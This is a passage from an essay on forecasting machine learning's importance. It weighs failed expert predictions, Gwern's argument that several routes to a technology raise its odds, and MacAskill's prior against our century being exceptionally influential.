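If the people best placed to know could be so wrong about the next few years, an expert's assurance that machine learning is about to stall deserves little confidence, and so does an expert's assurance about 2100.

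The researcher Michael Aird concluded that these cases are some evidence of experts' errors, but less clear evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest. For example, Rutherford may have concealed his real view to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous idea. Outside experts can also look foolish because they can't follow work that a government is keeping secret.

Fermi's forecast may not have been an error. When a colleague asked what he meant by "a remote possibility", he said ten per cent, and a single outcome can't show that estimate was wrong. Wright made his remark after a discouraging season of glider tests, and we know about it because he later recounted it as his own mistake.

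Aird thinks the way people chose the cases may be a bigger problem than the details of each case. Suppose experts say that 1,000 inventions are a long way off, and 20 of them arrive within a few years. Writers can then cite 20 striking examples of failed forecasts, although the experts were right 98% of the time. Like the famous failed forecasts about learning machines, these examples can't show how common such errors are, and nobody has collected the cases needed to find out.

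When an expert denies that something can be done, the expert's reasons are a better guide than their reputation. Rutherford was right that his own method, firing particles at atoms, used far more energy than it released. He was wrong to assume the same of methods nobody had thought of yet. Minsky and Papert later made the same mistake about neural networks. These cases concern whether something would soon exist, so they are more relevant to the arrival of human-level machines than to the importance of methods already in wide use.

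### Several routes to the same result

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern offers a general explanation for why critics wrongly predict that a technology will fail. A critic picks one way of building it, finds a step that looks very difficult, and concludes that the technology will fail. But there are often several ways to do each step, and the technology fails only if every way of doing some step fails. The Manhattan Project worked on several ways of producing material for a bomb at once because it needed only one to succeed.

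The number of methods available for each step can greatly change the odds that a technology will work. Suppose a technology needs four steps, and the critic gives the best-known method for each step a 50% chance. The chance that all four work is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each step instead has three independent methods, each with the same 50% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The chance that all four steps work is then 0.875⁴, or about 59%.

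Gwern accepts that step-by-step doubt is sometimes justified. The laws of physics can rule out a goal however people pursue it, and some technologies depend on one step with no known alternative. Gwern's example is breeding human embryos through many generations in a laboratory, which would require turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back.

Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake and count routes as independent when they all depend on the same thing. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one will work. But suppose all ten need much cheaper chips, which have a 20% chance of arriving, and each route has a 50% chance of working if they do. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 20%. Machine learning could become important through any of many routes, such as medicine, scientific research,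 office work and transport, but these all need chips, electricity and public trust, so they are far from independent.

Having many possible routes to a technology also makes it more likely to exist, but not necessarily important. Gwern includes hot-air balloons among the many ways to fly. A forecast in 1780 that people would soon fly would have come true within three years, because a balloon was enough. A forecast of cheap air travel would have depended on one particular route, which took nearly two centuries to succeed.

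### The prior against an exceptional century

A last argument is that very few people can live at the most important moment in history, so anyone who thinks they do is probably mistaken. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about machine learning. The philosopher William MacAskill developed it in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and then in his 2020 paper. He measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort now, instead of investing it for later.

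MacAskill starts by treating each of us as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if we are in that group as if we are not. A well-run randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of around 3. MacAskill compares this to being dealt a whole pack of cards in perfect order, when it is much easier to believe that nobody shuffled the pack than that the order arose by chance. He argues that it is likewise much easier to believe that our reasoning has gone wrong than that we are so influential.

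MacAskill also gives good reasons to think the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be confined to a short part of a long history, and we live in that part. Ord proposes a different prior that makes early people more likely to be influential. MacAskill rejects it, partly because the answer would depend heavily on which group of people you count. He concludes that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but probably not now.

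This is a serious objection to Karnofsky's argument that ours could be the most important century. But it hardly affects the forecast of machine learning's importance, which compares machine learning only with other developments of the twenty-first century. Every century has major developments, so the forecast doesn't require ours to be exceptional. Influence in MacAskill's sense also requires knowledge, so people can live through an enormous change without much power to steer it.

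The low prior matters more for the top of the Technological Richter scale. LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium by 2040. If level 9 technologies arrived once in a thousand years and level 10 technologies once in ten thousand, the chance of getting either in a given 15-year period would be about 1.7%. Raising that to 35% requires evidence about 30 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence that strong is hard to get from test scores and informal arguments, but a factor of 30 is far below 10 million.

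MacAskill cites Li Si as an example of how easily people overrate their own time. Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He couldn't have known about ten thousand ages. But Qin did unify China in 221 BC, and emperors ruled there for most of the next two thousand years. If Li Si had said only that unification would be a major development of his century, he would have been right.
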